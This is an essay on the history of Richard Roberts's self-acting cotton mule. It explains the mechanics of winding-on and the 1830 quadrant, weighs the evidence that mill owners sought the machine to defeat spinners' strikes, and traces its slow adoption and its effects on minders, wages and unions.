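# Richard Roberts's self-acting mule and the cotton spinners' strikes

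## How mule spinning worked and what Roberts automated

The self-acting mule was a cotton-spinning machine that the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented in 1825 and, in improved form, in 1830. Earlier mules needed a skilled man to control part of every spinning cycle. Roberts's machine went through the whole cycle under power, so in principle a less skilled worker could look after it. The trade called it the self-actor.

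Much of the self-acting mule's fame comes from the story that mill owners turned to Roberts because their spinners were on strike. In 1835 Andrew Ure, a chemist and champion of the factory system, praised the machine as a means of disciplining workers. Some later writers hold that it broke the spinners' power, and some treat it as a model case of employers choosing a technology for the control it gives them. Judging these claims requires knowing which part of the spinner's job the machine took over and why spinners had continued to do that part by hand for so long.

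### The mule and the man who worked it

Samuel Crompton, a weaver near Bolton, made the first mule around 1779. He combined the drawing rollers of Richard Arkwright's water-frame with the moving carriage of James Hargreaves's spinning jenny. The machine was named after the cross between a horse and a donkey because it was also a hybrid. The prototype had 48 spindles, the thin rods that twist the thread and then hold the finished yarn. A man supplied all the power.

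From the late 1790s a water wheel or steam engine drew the carriage outwards, while the spinner still pushed it back in. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) trace the later changes in *After the great inventions*, using 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery. Because the outward movement was powered, one man could run two mules set parallel to each other, pushing in the carriage of one while the engine drew out the other. The average advertised mule had about 100 spindles in the late 1780s and more than 300 after rapid improvement in the late 1820s, so a spinner with a typical pair controlled some 600 threads. Though partly powered, this was still a hand mule because the winding of the yarn depended on the spinner.

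Piecers, mostly children and youths, helped the spinner by joining broken threads, and scavengers cleaned the machines. A survey of 151 Lancashire factories in 1833 counted 3,797 mule spinners, 7,157 piecers and 1,247 scavengers, or roughly two piecers per spinner. Three Manchester mills that spun fine yarn averaged four piecers per spinner. The spinner commonly hired these assistants himself and paid them out of his own earnings, which made him close to a subcontractor.

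Employers paid spinners by the piece, and in December 1830 the rate for "40s" yarn was 42 pence per thousand hanks. (A hank is 840 yards. The count, here 40, is the number of hanks in a pound, so a higher count means finer yarn.) Maw and colleagues estimate that a spinner produced about 10,000 hanks a week, worth 35 shillings. About a quarter of that went to his piecers and scavengers, which left him 26 shillings and 3 pence. This is very close to the average earnings of 26 shillings that a government inquiry reported in 1833.

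A spinner in this position could do a lot of damage by leaving. His piecers had no work without him, the engine ran uselessly, and a replacement needed a skill that took years to learn. In *Richard Roberts, the Inventor*, a lecture to the Manchester Literary Club in 1879, Bailey recalled that when the spinners stopped the mills, the weavers, dyers, finishers and bleachers who depended on yarn were all thrown out of work too.

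The law on such stoppages changed just before Roberts took out his first patent. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages or shorten hours, though spinners formed societies anyway, often disguised as mutual insurance clubs. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824. Strikes followed, and in 1825 it passed a narrower law that let workers combine over wages and hours but punished intimidation, "molestation" and "obstruction", terms vague enough to cover much ordinary picketing. A spinners' union could now operate openly, but a man who broke his contract by walking out still risked prison under separate legislation. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, write that British workers of the early Industrial Revolution lacked the legal right to bargain collectively. That is plainly right for the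 years before 1824, but afterwards bargaining was lawful, although no employer had a duty to take part.

### The spinning cycle

A mule spins about five feet of yarn on every spindle, stops, winds it up, and starts again. Each outward run of the carriage, with the yarn it produces, is called a stretch.

The cycle begins with drawing out and twisting, which happen at the same time. Rollers at the back of the machine feed out rovings, soft ropes of cotton with hardly any twist, while the carriage moves away from the rollers with its spindles spinning. The yarn slips over the tip of the spindle at every turn, so each turn adds a twist without winding up any yarn. The article *Spinning* in the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes a refinement on Crompton's machine. Once the rollers had delivered enough cotton, they stopped, the spindles sped up to nearly double their speed, and the carriage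 kept moving at about half its former pace. The thread was therefore pulled hardest only as it gained enough twist to bear the strain. This also evened out the yarn, because twist runs first into the thin places and stiffens them, while the thick places are still soft and stretch. By 1820 the engine drove all of these movements.

When the carriage stops at the end of its run, a few coils of yarn are still wrapped around the bare top of each spindle, above the cop, the package of finished yarn. In the next step, called backing-off, the spindles turn backwards briefly to free these coils. Meanwhile, a long wire called the faller comes down across all the threads and carries them to the level of the cop, while a second wire, the counter-faller, rises from below to take up the slack. Coils stay on the tip if the spindles turn back too little, and the loose yarn snarls if they turn back too far.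 The right amount changes through the day as the cop grows taller and leaves less bare spindle above it. On the hand mule, the spinner judged this amount, turning the driving wheel back with one hand and controlling the faller with the other.

The carriage then runs back towards the rollers for winding-on, while the spindles turn forwards again and the faller guides the yarn on to the cop. The spinner pushed the carriage, set the speed of the spindles and worked the faller at the same time. When the carriage reached the rollers, he released the wires and the engine began another stretch.

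*Cotton Spinning Machinery*, an entry in Grace's Guide, an online reference work on British industrial history, describes much the same division of labour for the fully developed hand mule. Most of the motions had become automatic, but the spinner still controlled the speed of the backing-off, the inward run of the carriage, and the fallers.

### Why winding-on was the hard part

Drawing out suits an engine because every stretch is the same as the last. Winding-on is different each time. The number of turns a spindle needs to take up a length of yarn depends on the thickness of whatever the yarn is going round:

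turns = length of yarn ÷ (π × diameter)

To wind on a 60-inch stretch of yarn, a bare spindle a quarter of an inch across, with a circumference of about 0.79 inches, needs about 76 turns. A cop an inch and a quarter across, with a circumference of about 3.93 inches, needs about 15. These diameters are illustrative, but a machine that gave the same number of turns every time would fail almost at once. One turn too many on the thick cop would need nearly four inches more yarn than the stretch contains, snapping threads along the whole carriage, while one turn too few would leave the same length slack.

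The cop's conical top is the other half of the difficulty. Each stretch of yarn goes on in a layer that runs down quickly to the wide base of the cone and then climbs in close coils to the narrow nose. If the cone measures an inch and a quarter at the base and a quarter of an inch at the nose, the spindles must turn five times as fast at the nose as at the base for the same carriage speed. So the spindle speed has to vary within every stretch, and the pattern of variation has to change from one stretch to the next while the bottom of the cop is filling out.

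The spinner wound several hundred threads at once by eye and feel, adjusting his push on the carriage to the turning of the spindles. Some mistakes showed up only later. Yarn wound too loosely made a spongy nose on the cop, and several coils could come away in a tangle when someone unwound it.

### Roberts's headstock and the trial of 1825

Before Roberts, William Kelly of New Lanark and William Eaton had both built mules that were partly or wholly self-acting, but neither machine displaced the hand spinner. Roberts was a toolmaker. According to the Science Museum Group's *Roberts, Richard 1789*, he worked in a quarry until he was 20, then as a pattern-maker, and later in London for the machine-tool builder Henry Maudslay, before opening his own business in Manchester in 1816. He devised his mule in 1824, a year after going into partnership with Thomas Sharp, and patented it in March 1825.

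Roberts changed little about the rollers, spindles and carriage, but he redesigned the headstock, the block of gearing that drives them. Bailey lists the claims in the 1825 patent. When the main driving wheel reversed for backing-off, it also lowered the faller, so one motion did two of the spinner's jobs. During winding-on, an arm connected to the faller travelled along a piece called the shaper, whose profile raised and lowered the faller wire to guide the yarn and form the cop. Cams, springs and contact wheels switched the machine from one phase to the next. The list does not include the quadrant, which later governed spindle speed during winding.

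On 17 November 1825 the *Leeds Intelligencer* carried a Manchester paper's report of the machine at work, reprinted in *Richard Roberts* (Grace's Guide). Roberts had fitted his headstock to a new mule of 120 spindles in a room heated only by pans of charcoal, and the rovings were in poor condition. After some adjustment the mule spun nineteen stretches of 40s yarn without breaking a thread. It then generally ran for half an hour at a time without a break on the inward run. The reporter rightly considered this the proper test, since breaks on the outward run had nothing to do with Roberts's invention.

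The rest of the article reads like a prospectus. It claims "complete success", says the mule spins at least as well as any hand spinner, and expects it to produce finer yarn than anyone could spin by hand. It also says the new headstock would cost little more than an old one and could be fitted directly to mill owners' existing mules. On the crucial matter of winding, it says that "the tension of the yarn in winding on is always precisely the same", but it does not explain how, saying that readers would need engravings.

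The trial was short and used a small machine. At the output per spindle that Maw and colleagues give for 40s yarn in the early 1830s, nineteen stretches would take about nine minutes of a twelve-hour day, and mules of around 200 spindles were common by the 1820s. The trial shows that the mechanism could wind yarn without breaking it with the inventor watching, but not that it could do so month after month in a mill. The 1825 design did not succeed commercially.

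### The quadrant of 1830

Roberts's 1830 patent dealt with the weak point. Its central device was the quadrant, an arm hinged at its foot that swings through about a quarter of a circle. A chain runs from a nut on this arm to a drum on the carriage. As the carriage runs in, it moves away from the arm and the chain unwinds from the drum, turning the drum, which drives the spindles.

If the arm stood still, each inch of carriage travel would pull off an inch of chain, and the spindles would turn in constant proportion to the carriage's travel. But gearing makes the arm follow the carriage, tilting from upright towards horizontal. At first the nut moves almost straight forwards and keeps pace with the carriage for much of the way, so little chain unwinds. Later it moves mostly downwards and hardly follows the carriage, so the chain unwinds quickly.

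For example, suppose the carriage travels 60 inches, the arm swings evenly through its quarter circle, and the nut sits 30 inches up the arm. Ignoring the slope of the chain, the first 20 inches of travel unwind 5 inches of chain, the next 20 unwind about 9, and the last 20 about 16. The spindles therefore start slowly and finish fast, as a cone of yarn requires. With the nut down at the hinge, each 20 inches of travel unwinds 20 inches of chain, which suits a bare spindle.

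To adjust the winding from stretch to stretch, a screw moved the nut outwards from near the hinge as the bottom of the cop thickened. In the example, moving it from the hinge to the 30-inch mark reduces the chain unwound from 60 inches to 30. If 60 inches of chain gives the 76 turns that a bare spindle needs, 30 inches gives 38, about right for a cop whose surface averages half an inch across. Once the bottom had reached its full width, the nut could stay where it was while the cop grew taller. The swinging arm thus made both of the adjustments that the spinner had made by touch.

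Engineers' histories therefore tend to date the working self-actor from this patent. *Cotton mule spinning after Richard Roberts* (2022) dates the "successful self-acting mule" to 1830. Maurice de Jongh of Warrington, who patented a self-acting mule on the same day as Roberts in 1825, may deserve some of the credit. In 1846 a London newspaper reported a general understanding that neither man's machine would work without a principle in the other's patent, and that Roberts's firm had bought de Jongh's rights.

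At first the 1830 machine spun only coarse and lower-medium counts, far coarser than the superfine yarn the newspaper had forecast. In 1847 Roberts patented toothed gears to replace some of the bands and pulleys, and a firmer mounting for the quadrant. On mules of the late nineteenth century, the tension of the threads helped to set the nut. When the threads pulled too tight, they pressed down the counter-faller, which engaged a catch and turned the screw.

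### How much labour the earlier mules had already saved

The labour needed to spin cotton had already fallen enormously in the half-century before the self-actor arrived, and it is easy to credit the machine with some of that earlier saving by mistake. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on the historian Stanley Chapman, give these figures for the hours of work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton.

| Method | Date | Hours per 100 lb |
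|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning | early 1700s | over 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule | 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Hand mule with powered outward run | about 1795 | 300 |

Harold Catling, the standard historian of the mule, extended the series to 1825, when he estimated that a pound of cotton needed little more than an hour. According to Maw and colleagues, this estimate is for a mule with a powered outward run and a spinner still doing the winding, not for the self-acting mule that Roberts first patented that year.

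They also question Catling's starting point. His estimates are for 80s, a much finer yarn than the industry's average. Nobody in Britain spun 80s before the mule existed, so he had to take his hand-spinning rate from India. His use of 80s makes the first drop look steeper than it was for ordinary yarn. They instead measure hanks per worker per day, counting a child as half a worker. Output by this measure was 8 for the hand wheel, 40 for Crompton's first mule, about 141 for the hand mule of the 1790s and about 828 for the hand mule of the early 1830s, even though the wheel was spinning coarse 16s and the mules 40s.

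The last of those increases, nearly sixfold, came from 76 per cent more spindles on each mule, 39 per cent more mules per worker, and 140 per cent more yarn from each spindle, mostly because the machines ran faster. The baseline for any gain from the self-actor is that mule, which already produced about a hundred times as many hanks per worker as the spinning wheel.

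## Was it commissioned to defeat strikes? The testimony

The story that a strike sent mill owners to Roberts comes mainly from accounts written at least ten years later. These accounts differ on where and when it happened and on how willing Roberts was.

### The strike and the deputation

The fullest account is *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, a memoir from 1863, when Roberts was still alive. According to Smiles, the masters began to wonder during a long spinners' strike in 1824 whether a mule could run in and out by itself. For some time they could find no mechanic willing even to consider it. Then a Mr Ashton of Stalybridge, a cotton town east of Manchester, called on Roberts with two other leading mill owners. Roberts cut them short, saying he knew nothing about cotton spinning. The strike continued, and a second visit also failed. On the third visit they appealed to Thomas Sharp, Roberts's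 partner, who had the capital, and Sharp promised to try to persuade Roberts. Roberts had been thinking about the problem since the first visit, and he now said he could solve it. After four months of close study, he produced the machine he patented in 1825.

Andrew Ure's version, published in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* in 1835, is shorter and mentions no refusals. Ure places the strike at Hyde, Stalybridge and the neighbouring townships but gives no date. In his account, several owners feared losing their business to France, Belgium and the United States, so they asked Sharp's firm to put Roberts to work on a self-acting mule. They promised to be generous in adopting whatever he invented and visited often to urge him on. Roberts had a machine within a few months.

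In his 1879 lecture, Bailey gives neither a place nor a date for the mill owners' approach to Roberts. He says Roberts at first turned them away because he was busy with a locomotive, then had a hand mule set up in the works so that he could study its movements. The locomotive must be a mistake, because according to Smiles the firm took up locomotives only after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. The hand mule is easier to believe, since Bailey's father had been one of Roberts's foremen.

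"Hyde and Stalybridge, 1824" therefore combines Ure's places with Smiles's date. The date is plausible because Roberts took out his patent in March 1825, so four months of study would have begun by about November 1824, a few months after Parliament repealed the Combination Acts. The place is less certain, since Smiles puts Ashton in Stalybridge, while Ure elsewhere in his book describes a Mr Ashton's large mills at Hyde. The same district had a major spinners' strike in the winter of 1830–31, which Ure's informants would have remembered better than one ten years old. Without Smiles's account, it would be hard to rule out that Ure had mixed up the two strikes.

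The district had seen conflict before 1824. In March 1834 The Spectator described a strike of 1810 in which all the spinners of Manchester, Stockport, Hyde and several other towns stopped work, leaving more than 30,000 people unemployed. The spinners wanted the country masters to pay Manchester wages.

"Commissioned" may be too strong a word. The mill owners asked for a machine and promised to be good customers, but none of these accounts mentions them paying for the work. The machine-makers took the risk. Ure had heard that Roberts's partners spent £12,000 on perfecting the machine, and Grace's Guide reports that the firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits by 1839.

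### Ure and the "Iron Man"

Ure trained as a physician in Glasgow, where he taught chemistry and mechanics and gave popular evening lectures. He moved to London in 1830 to work as a consulting chemist. The Spectator reported in July 1835 that many of his pupils had wanted a systematic account of how science applied to the useful arts, and that he had planned a tour of factories to check and extend his knowledge. He based *The Philosophy of Manufactures* on his visits to textile mills.

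Ure spends much of the book arguing the manufacturers' case, and he got much of his information from them. He attacks the 1833 law restricting children's factory work, the doctors who had testified against the mills, and the trade unions.

Ure treats the self-actor as a victory. He writes that the machine seems to have "the thought, feeling, and tact of the experienced workman". The workers call it the Iron Man, and Ure describes it as "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes". He claims that news of it spread dismay through the spinners' union and broke the union's power long before the machine was ready. From this he concludes that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

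Ure finds the same law in other trades. When Manchester's fine spinners resisted wage cuts, their employers lengthened the mules and dismissed some of the men. Calico printers tried to control how many apprentices a firm could take, and the owners turned to machines that printed four or five colours.

His last example rests on little evidence. He saw placards around Manchester advertising for men to dress warps (prepare yarn for the power loom) and concluded that the existing dressers had become "refractory". Soon afterwards he noticed a new dressing machine in an engineer's workshop and called it the "corollary of the strike". He offers no other evidence that there had been a strike. He saw the machine so soon after the placards that its maker had probably begun work on it before they went up.

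Ure may still be right about the trouble at Hyde. He names the towns and the firm, and a false story about living manufacturers would have been easy to contradict. But he was using the story to illustrate a law, and he readily attributed new machines to strikes. His claim about why the owners wanted the self-actor is therefore weaker evidence than his claim that they asked for it.

### Marx's use of Ure

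In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx retold Ure's story but reversed its moral. His chapter on machinery argues that machinery competes with workers for jobs and that employers also deliberately use it as a weapon against them. He says one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 "for the sole purpose" of arming capital against workers' revolts, and he puts the self-acting mule at the head of them. He had already claimed in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that strikes in England regularly led to new machines.

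Marx's evidence on the mule consists of Ure's sentences about order and docility. His evidence on machine tools is better, because it comes from an employer describing his own motives and his own works. The engineer James Nasmyth told an official commission that he had introduced self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851, and that they had allowed him to cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750 and had raised his profits. Marx has no such statement from Ashton, Sharp or Roberts.

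He values Ure as an enemy who says openly what other defenders of the factory conceal. He also points out that Ure contradicts himself. Ure warns workers that their strikes speed up the introduction of machinery, yet a few pages earlier he says the factory system would have grown faster without such conflicts.

An admission is good evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, but Ure was boasting. His story was flattering to manufacturers and a warning to their workers of what would happen if they went on strike. So Marx's agreement with Ure doesn't make the events of 1824 any more certain.

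### Which accounts are independent?

Smiles is a more useful witness because he gives details that Ure does not, including Ashton's name, the three visits and what Roberts was thinking between them. Elsewhere in the memoir he introduces an anecdote from Roberts's youth with "He relates", which suggests that Roberts was one of his informants. The story of the visits probably came from Roberts too. If so, Roberts was in his seventies and recalling events from nearly forty years earlier.

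It also follows a pattern that Smiles liked. In his telling, Roberts said he knew nothing about electromagnets when someone raised the subject, then won a prize for the most powerful one. In 1848 the contractors for the Conway bridge, delayed by combinations among their workmen, begged him for a machine to punch iron plates, and he eventually agreed. Smiles remarks that this resembles the origin of the mule. Bailey, however, attributes the punching machine to the need for holes that lined up exactly and doesn't mention any trouble with the workmen.

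Roberts's obituary in the *Manchester Times* of 19 March 1864, reprinted by Grace's Guide, repeats the story of the three visits but names Smiles as its source, so it can't confirm his account. Bailey's version may be partly independent. According to a newspaper report summarised by Grace's Guide, some of Roberts's former employees, including Bailey's father, entertained Roberts at an inn in September 1861 and exchanged anecdotes about the introduction of the mule. Evidently these stories were circulating among his old workmen before Smiles published his memoir. By 1879, however, Bailey could also have read Smiles.

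The remaining sources are Ure, who relied on manufacturers, and Smiles, who probably relied on Roberts. Both say that mill owners approached the firm through Sharp during a spinners' strike, and that Roberts knew little about spinning at the time. Their agreement is reasonable evidence that the owners made the request, though Smiles could have taken the outline from Ure.

The nearest contemporary record, a November 1825 newspaper report on the machine's trial, doesn't mention a strike or a deputation. It comes closest to mentioning the spinner's replacement when it says that people of only "moderate mechanical skill" would have to manage the machine.

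A newspaper's failure to mention a strike is weak evidence, as a later case shows. In December 1836 a Preston paper reported that local mill owners were considering self-actors. It said their main aim was to employ adults such as hand-weavers as piecers, because the Factory Act had restricted the employment of children. Preston's spinners were on strike at the time, but the report doesn't mention it. The Manchester reporter in 1825 could have left out a strike in the same way. The evidence for the request still comes from later recollections, and no letter, contract or minute from 1824 or 1825 supports it.

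### Testing the story against the dates

Inventors had been trying to make the mule self-acting for more than thirty years before Ashton's visits. William Kelly, the manager at New Lanark, patented a version in 1792. By his own later account, he hoped to have boys and girls do the spinning, but lost interest once one man could run two large mules, because a self-acting mule would then have saved little. Smiles also names William Strutt of Derby as an early inventor, and William Eaton patented a design in 1818. According to the 1825 newspaper report, such machines had failed partly because they took too long to bring the carriage back in.

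The 1824 strike might explain why the search for a self-acting mule resumed when it did, though not why people wanted one. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) quotes an 1836 passage by a writer named Wheeler, who said that ingenious men had been working on mechanisation for 24 years, but most eagerly when manufacturers faced an actual or threatened strike.

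Maurice de Jongh, whose rival patent had the same date as Roberts's, is harder to fit into this explanation. His machine was reportedly at work by November 1825. The newspaper called the shared date "a singular coincidence". Grace's Guide hints that it was less of a coincidence than it looks, but doesn't say why. None of the accounts mentions a deputation visiting de Jongh. Perhaps the strikes prompted him too, in which case they mattered well beyond one group of mill owners. If they didn't, de Jongh was going to patent a self-acting mule in 1825 whether or not Ashton persuaded Roberts.

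The machine itself can have had little effect on the strike that prompted it. Roberts was still demonstrating a roughly built version in November 1825, and that design failed commercially, so until 1830 it could have worked only as a threat. Ure claims that the threat was enough, but a more ordinary explanation for the quiet that followed is an economic downturn. Aurich and Dittmar, drawing on the labour historian G. D. H. Cole, write that the downturn held the unions back from 1825 to 1828, and that they resumed their advance as trade recovered in 1829. If news of Roberts's machine had crushed the spinners' union, the union would not have recovered so readily while the machine was still unsuccessful.

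The later strikes are only loosely connected to the 1830 patent. Manchester's fine spinners struck for about six months in 1829, while Roberts was still improving his design, and this may have encouraged his partners to keep funding the work. But fine spinners were the hardest for him to replace, since even the 1830 machine spun only coarse and medium yarn. The strike around Ashton and Stalybridge began in December 1830, after Roberts had taken out the second patent that summer, so it can't have prompted the design, though it could have helped to sell the machine.

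Neither Ure nor Smiles connects the second patent with a particular strike, and the delay has other explanations. Roberts spent parts of 1826 and 1827 setting up a machine works at Mulhouse in France, and he was seriously ill in February 1827. His partners had a large investment to recover, which was reason enough to continue after the original strike ended.

### Strikes or wages?

The economic historian Tine Bruland argued in a 1982 article that industrial conflict can lead to technical innovation. Her three cases, all from textiles, are the self-acting mule, calico-printing machinery and the wool-combing machine. High wages give an employer a reason to save labour anywhere in the factory, but a strike by one group of workers shows him which operation can halt everything else, and so which one he most needs to mechanise. The economist Nathan Rosenberg had made a similar argument in 1976,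 calling strikes "focusing devices" for inventors.

The mule fits this argument well because winding-on was the one part of the cycle that still gave the spinner bargaining power. The dates pose the same problem for the wool-combing case. A writer in 1834 said the wool-combers' strike of 1833 had caused the invention of the machine that replaced them, but Edmund Cartwright had patented a combing machine some forty years earlier. In both trades, strikes better explain the renewed effort to develop a machine than the original idea for one.

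The rival view is that employers needed no motive beyond cheaper labour. Ure himself says that the constant aim of improvements in machinery is to do without human labour or make it cheaper, by using women and children in place of men. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued more broadly that high British wages encouraged labour-saving inventions, though his main evidence concerns the first spinning machines of the 1760s. The two motives can be set side by side in a simple sum for one year:

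gain = wages saved + (chance of a strike × loss from a strike) − extra cost of the machine

If the wages saved exceed the extra cost, the owner should want the machine even if his spinners never strike. Strikes can change his decision only when the wages saved don't cover the extra cost.

Ure's own figures suggest that the saving could be modest. At a Stockport mill he admired, six youths at 14 shillings a week and two young boys ran three pairs of self-actors. That is 28 shillings a pair before paying the boys. Ure gives the weekly wages of mule spinners as 35 and 40 shillings, without saying whether their assistants' pay came out of that. The difference is 7 to 12 shillings a week, which could be small enough for the fear of strikes to have decided the matter. But the comparison ignores how much yarn each pair produced, and a larger or faster self-actor would have saved more on each pound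 of yarn. The figures also date from about 1834, and nobody recorded what the owners expected to save in 1824.

The timing somewhat favours strikes as the explanation. Aurich and Dittmar find no rise in factory spinners' wages before the self-actor's invention, so a sudden increase in the cost of labour can't explain why it came in 1825. Steadily high wages could still have been an incentive that no engineer was able to act on earlier. Roberts had precise machine tools he had made himself and, from 1823, a partner with money, neither of which Kelly had in 1792.

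Aurich and Dittmar also test the wider claim statistically, comparing more than 500 strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1849 with the number of patents in each industry and year. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 per cent more patents across all industries and 2.3 per cent more in textiles, where the figure rose sharply after unions became legal in 1824. The relationship held when they allowed for current and past wages and output in each industry, which is hard to explain if labour costs were the only motive.

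In Aurich and Dittmar's preliminary draft, textile strikes after 1824 were associated with more patents of above-average quality and more in the top quarter, but not with more in the top 5 per cent, where one would expect to find Roberts's mule. Aurich and Dittmar state as fact that owners facing a strike hired Roberts. Their figures make such a response more believable, but they rely on the same later accounts as everyone else for what happened in his case.

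## What happened in the mills: adoption, wages and unions

By 1839 Roberts's partners had recovered only £7,000 of the £12,000 they had put into the self-actor. Patents then lasted fourteen years, so the March 1825 patent was about to expire, and according to Grace's Guide the firm successfully petitioned for an extension. Since 1835 the Privy Council had been able to extend a patent if the inventor had earned too little from it, so the firm had good reason to make its profits look small. Even so, the return was disappointing for a machine that mill owners had supposedly pleaded for.

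### How the self-actor spread

Nobody counted self-actors year by year. Maw and colleagues cite a merchant firm's estimate of 13 million mule spindles in the United Kingdom in 1845, but this includes both hand mules and self-actors. Government returns recorded the number of spindles from 1850 but did not distinguish between types of machine. The best evidence of their adoption comes from people in the trade.

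Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, concludes that the self-actor spread slowly despite the savings it offered. A Mr Andrew told the British Association in 1887 that for a long time few firms could afford it. Some owners also doubted whether it worked, and before the 1860s only "the more venturous spinners" would equip a whole mill with it.

The self-actor took twenty to thirty years from the patent of 1830 to displace the hand mule in spinning coarse and medium yarn. The German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz writes in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* (published in English in 1895) that the self-actor had the advantage in England by mid-century. Chapman puts the end of the changeover for these yarns between about 1850 and 1860. When the American Civil War then cut off the usual cotton supply, mills had to use short-fibred Indian cotton, and machine-makers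 improved their mules to handle it.

Fine spinning took about another twenty years to adopt the self-actor. In Bolton, Preston, Manchester and Chorley the hand mule competed strongly with it. J. T. Fielding, secretary of the Bolton spinners' union, reported in 1882 that the pairs of hand mules in his district had fallen from 1,300 to 516 in five years. Schulze-Gaevernitz estimates only 80 pairs for the whole of Lancashire in 1883. Both figures can be right only if most of Bolton's remaining pairs disappeared within about a year. Fielding's is probably the better one, since his members worked the machines. Glasgow gave up its last hand mules in about 1887, and a few were still spinning extremely fine yarn in Lancashire when Chapman wrote.

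### Why fine spinners kept the hand mule

The main trouble was winding-on, the job Roberts had set out to mechanise. For many years the self-actor did it imperfectly, and fine yarn breaks most easily. The cotton was also expensive, so broken thread could easily cancel out what the machine saved in wages. In fine spinning, waste accounted for about a fifth of the cost of cotton in 1811, according to Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*.

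The self-acting mule also saved less on fine yarn, because mules spin it slowly. Chapman explains that the last hand mules could still make a profit because their carriages moved so slowly that one man could easily push a pair of them. At the speeds usual in Oldham, where mills spun coarser yarn, hand mules would not have been profitable.

Power was another cost. According to Schulze-Gaevernitz, a hand mule needed 0.004 horsepower per spindle and a self-actor 0.0065. A pair of mules with 600 spindles in total would therefore need 3.9 horsepower instead of 2.4, and the self-actor also required more preparatory machinery. G. N. von Tunzelmann argued in his 1978 history of steam power that the price of power held back the self-actor's spread to finer yarn. The machine used steam for work that a man had done by hand, so it became worth buying for more kinds of yarn as higher-pressure engines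 made steam power cheaper from the 1840s.

Labour relations also contributed to that change. MacKenzie (1984) notes in *Marx and the Machine* that von Tunzelmann largely agreed with Marx that employers raised boiler pressures and running speeds to get more work out of a shorter day. The cost of power helps to explain why adoption quickened around mid-century, but it explains less about Bolton, where 1,300 pairs of hand mules were still running in the late 1870s, long after steam had become cheap. The quality of the winding is a better explanation there.

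### The Preston mills and the shortage of children

Chapman says that spinners' unions, by their turbulence and "extravagant demands", forced the self-actor into use in some places. Other employers had different reasons for adopting it. According to the Preston newspaper report of December 1836, many of the owners who hoped to employ hand-weavers as piecers were writing to Roberts's firm about converting some of their mules. James Smith of Deanston, who had patented a rival self-actor, was in Preston the same week to find a local firm to build his.

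They could pay the weavers more than weaving did. They were short of young workers because the Factory Act of 1833 had barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, while the mules ran for about twelve.

The report doesn't explain why a mill needed self-actors before it could employ adult piecers. Presumably the owners expected to pay the adults out of what they saved on spinners' wages. The scheme may also have been less kind than it sounds, because adult piecers would have given the owners replacements when the spinners struck. But children were in short supply, which gave an owner a reason to buy self-actors even if he had no dispute with his spinners.

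### Why a grown man still ran the machine

Chapman writes that when a self-actor was in good order, the spinner had only to supervise the headstocks and join broken threads. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, a study of the manufacturer Samuel Oldknow's records for 1788–1792, finds that physical strength was the main reason mule spinning became men's work, even before it moved into factories. Large Manchester mills still had women and boys working small mules in 1818, but the long, heavy carriages that followed favoured men. Once steam pushed the carriage, strength no longer protected the spinner's position, and employers could in theory have put women or youths in charge.

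Male spinners generally kept their posts as the chief operatives on the self-actors, under the name of minders. William Lazonick examined why in a 1979 article, *Industrial Relations and Technical Change*. His evidence for the early years included testimony from workers and overlookers to the factory commissioners of 1833. For later decades he drew on the *Cotton Factory Times*, a newspaper for mill workers, and on union reports and wage lists, which he used again in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981). As MacKenzie summarises the 1979 article, the minders built a strong union, won standard wage lists and kept a fair degree of control over their work.

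Lazonick argues that employers kept the minder because they needed him as a supervisor. The minder earned by the piece and paid his piecers out of his earnings, so he had his own reasons to drive them hard. Lancashire's many competing spinning firms had little management of their own and would have had to hire overlookers if they removed him. Huberman takes the overlookers' rising real wages as a sign that they were scarce. The minder's supervision could be brutal. A survey of nineteen fine-spinning firms found that 48 per cent of spinners physically punished their piecers.

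The arrangement also influenced the machinery. According to MacKenzie's summary, employers preferred mules slightly less automatic than engineers could have made them. On a more automatic mule, an inattentive minder produced snarls, which he could hide in the middle of a cop. On a less automatic one, the same lapse caused a "sawney", in which several hundred threads all broke at once. Everyone could see a sawney, and the minder lost piecework earnings until he had mended it.

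Mary Freifeld's 1986 article, *Technological Change and the "Self-Acting" Mule*, disputes the idea that the machine removed the skill from spinning. It argues that the minder still needed a spinner's knowledge to keep the winding right and the mule in adjustment. Women could have learned this, but by the time the self-actor arrived they had largely lost their place on hand mules, and there was no older generation of women spinners to teach them. Schulze-Gaevernitz had reached a similar conclusion about skill in the 1890s. He thought adult spinners remained because young helpers could not mind such complicated machines alone.

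Freifeld's argument explains why employers couldn't simply put an untrained woman or boy in charge. Lazonick's argument about the need for supervision doesn't fully explain this. But skill cannot account for the minder's pay. Lazonick's 1981 figures imply that in the 1890s an Oldham "big piecer", the senior assistant, earned slightly less than half as much per hour as his minder, though many big piecers knew the same mules well from years of work on them. They lacked a minder's position, and Lazonick's account of authority in the mill explains how minders could keep so much of the money.

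### Rules that came before the machine

Huberman's study of the 1810–1840 record books of M'Connel and Kennedy, a fine-spinning firm in Manchester, shows how much control spinners had in a mill without self-actors. The spinners would not raise output unless they shared in the gains. Because they controlled how the work was done, the firm had to accept their demand for stable piece rates, which the Manchester price list of 1829 set down. When trade was bad, the firm could run the mill for shorter hours, as it did for most of 1837.

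The list was a mixed result for the union. The fine spinners had struck in 1829 against lower piece rates on longer mules, and lost. By the end, strike pay had fallen to 2s 3d a week. The final ballot produced a majority of three for continuing, but the leaders, anxious to end the strike, announced the opposite result. Yet the list lasted, and fine spinners in Manchester earned more than those in districts without one.

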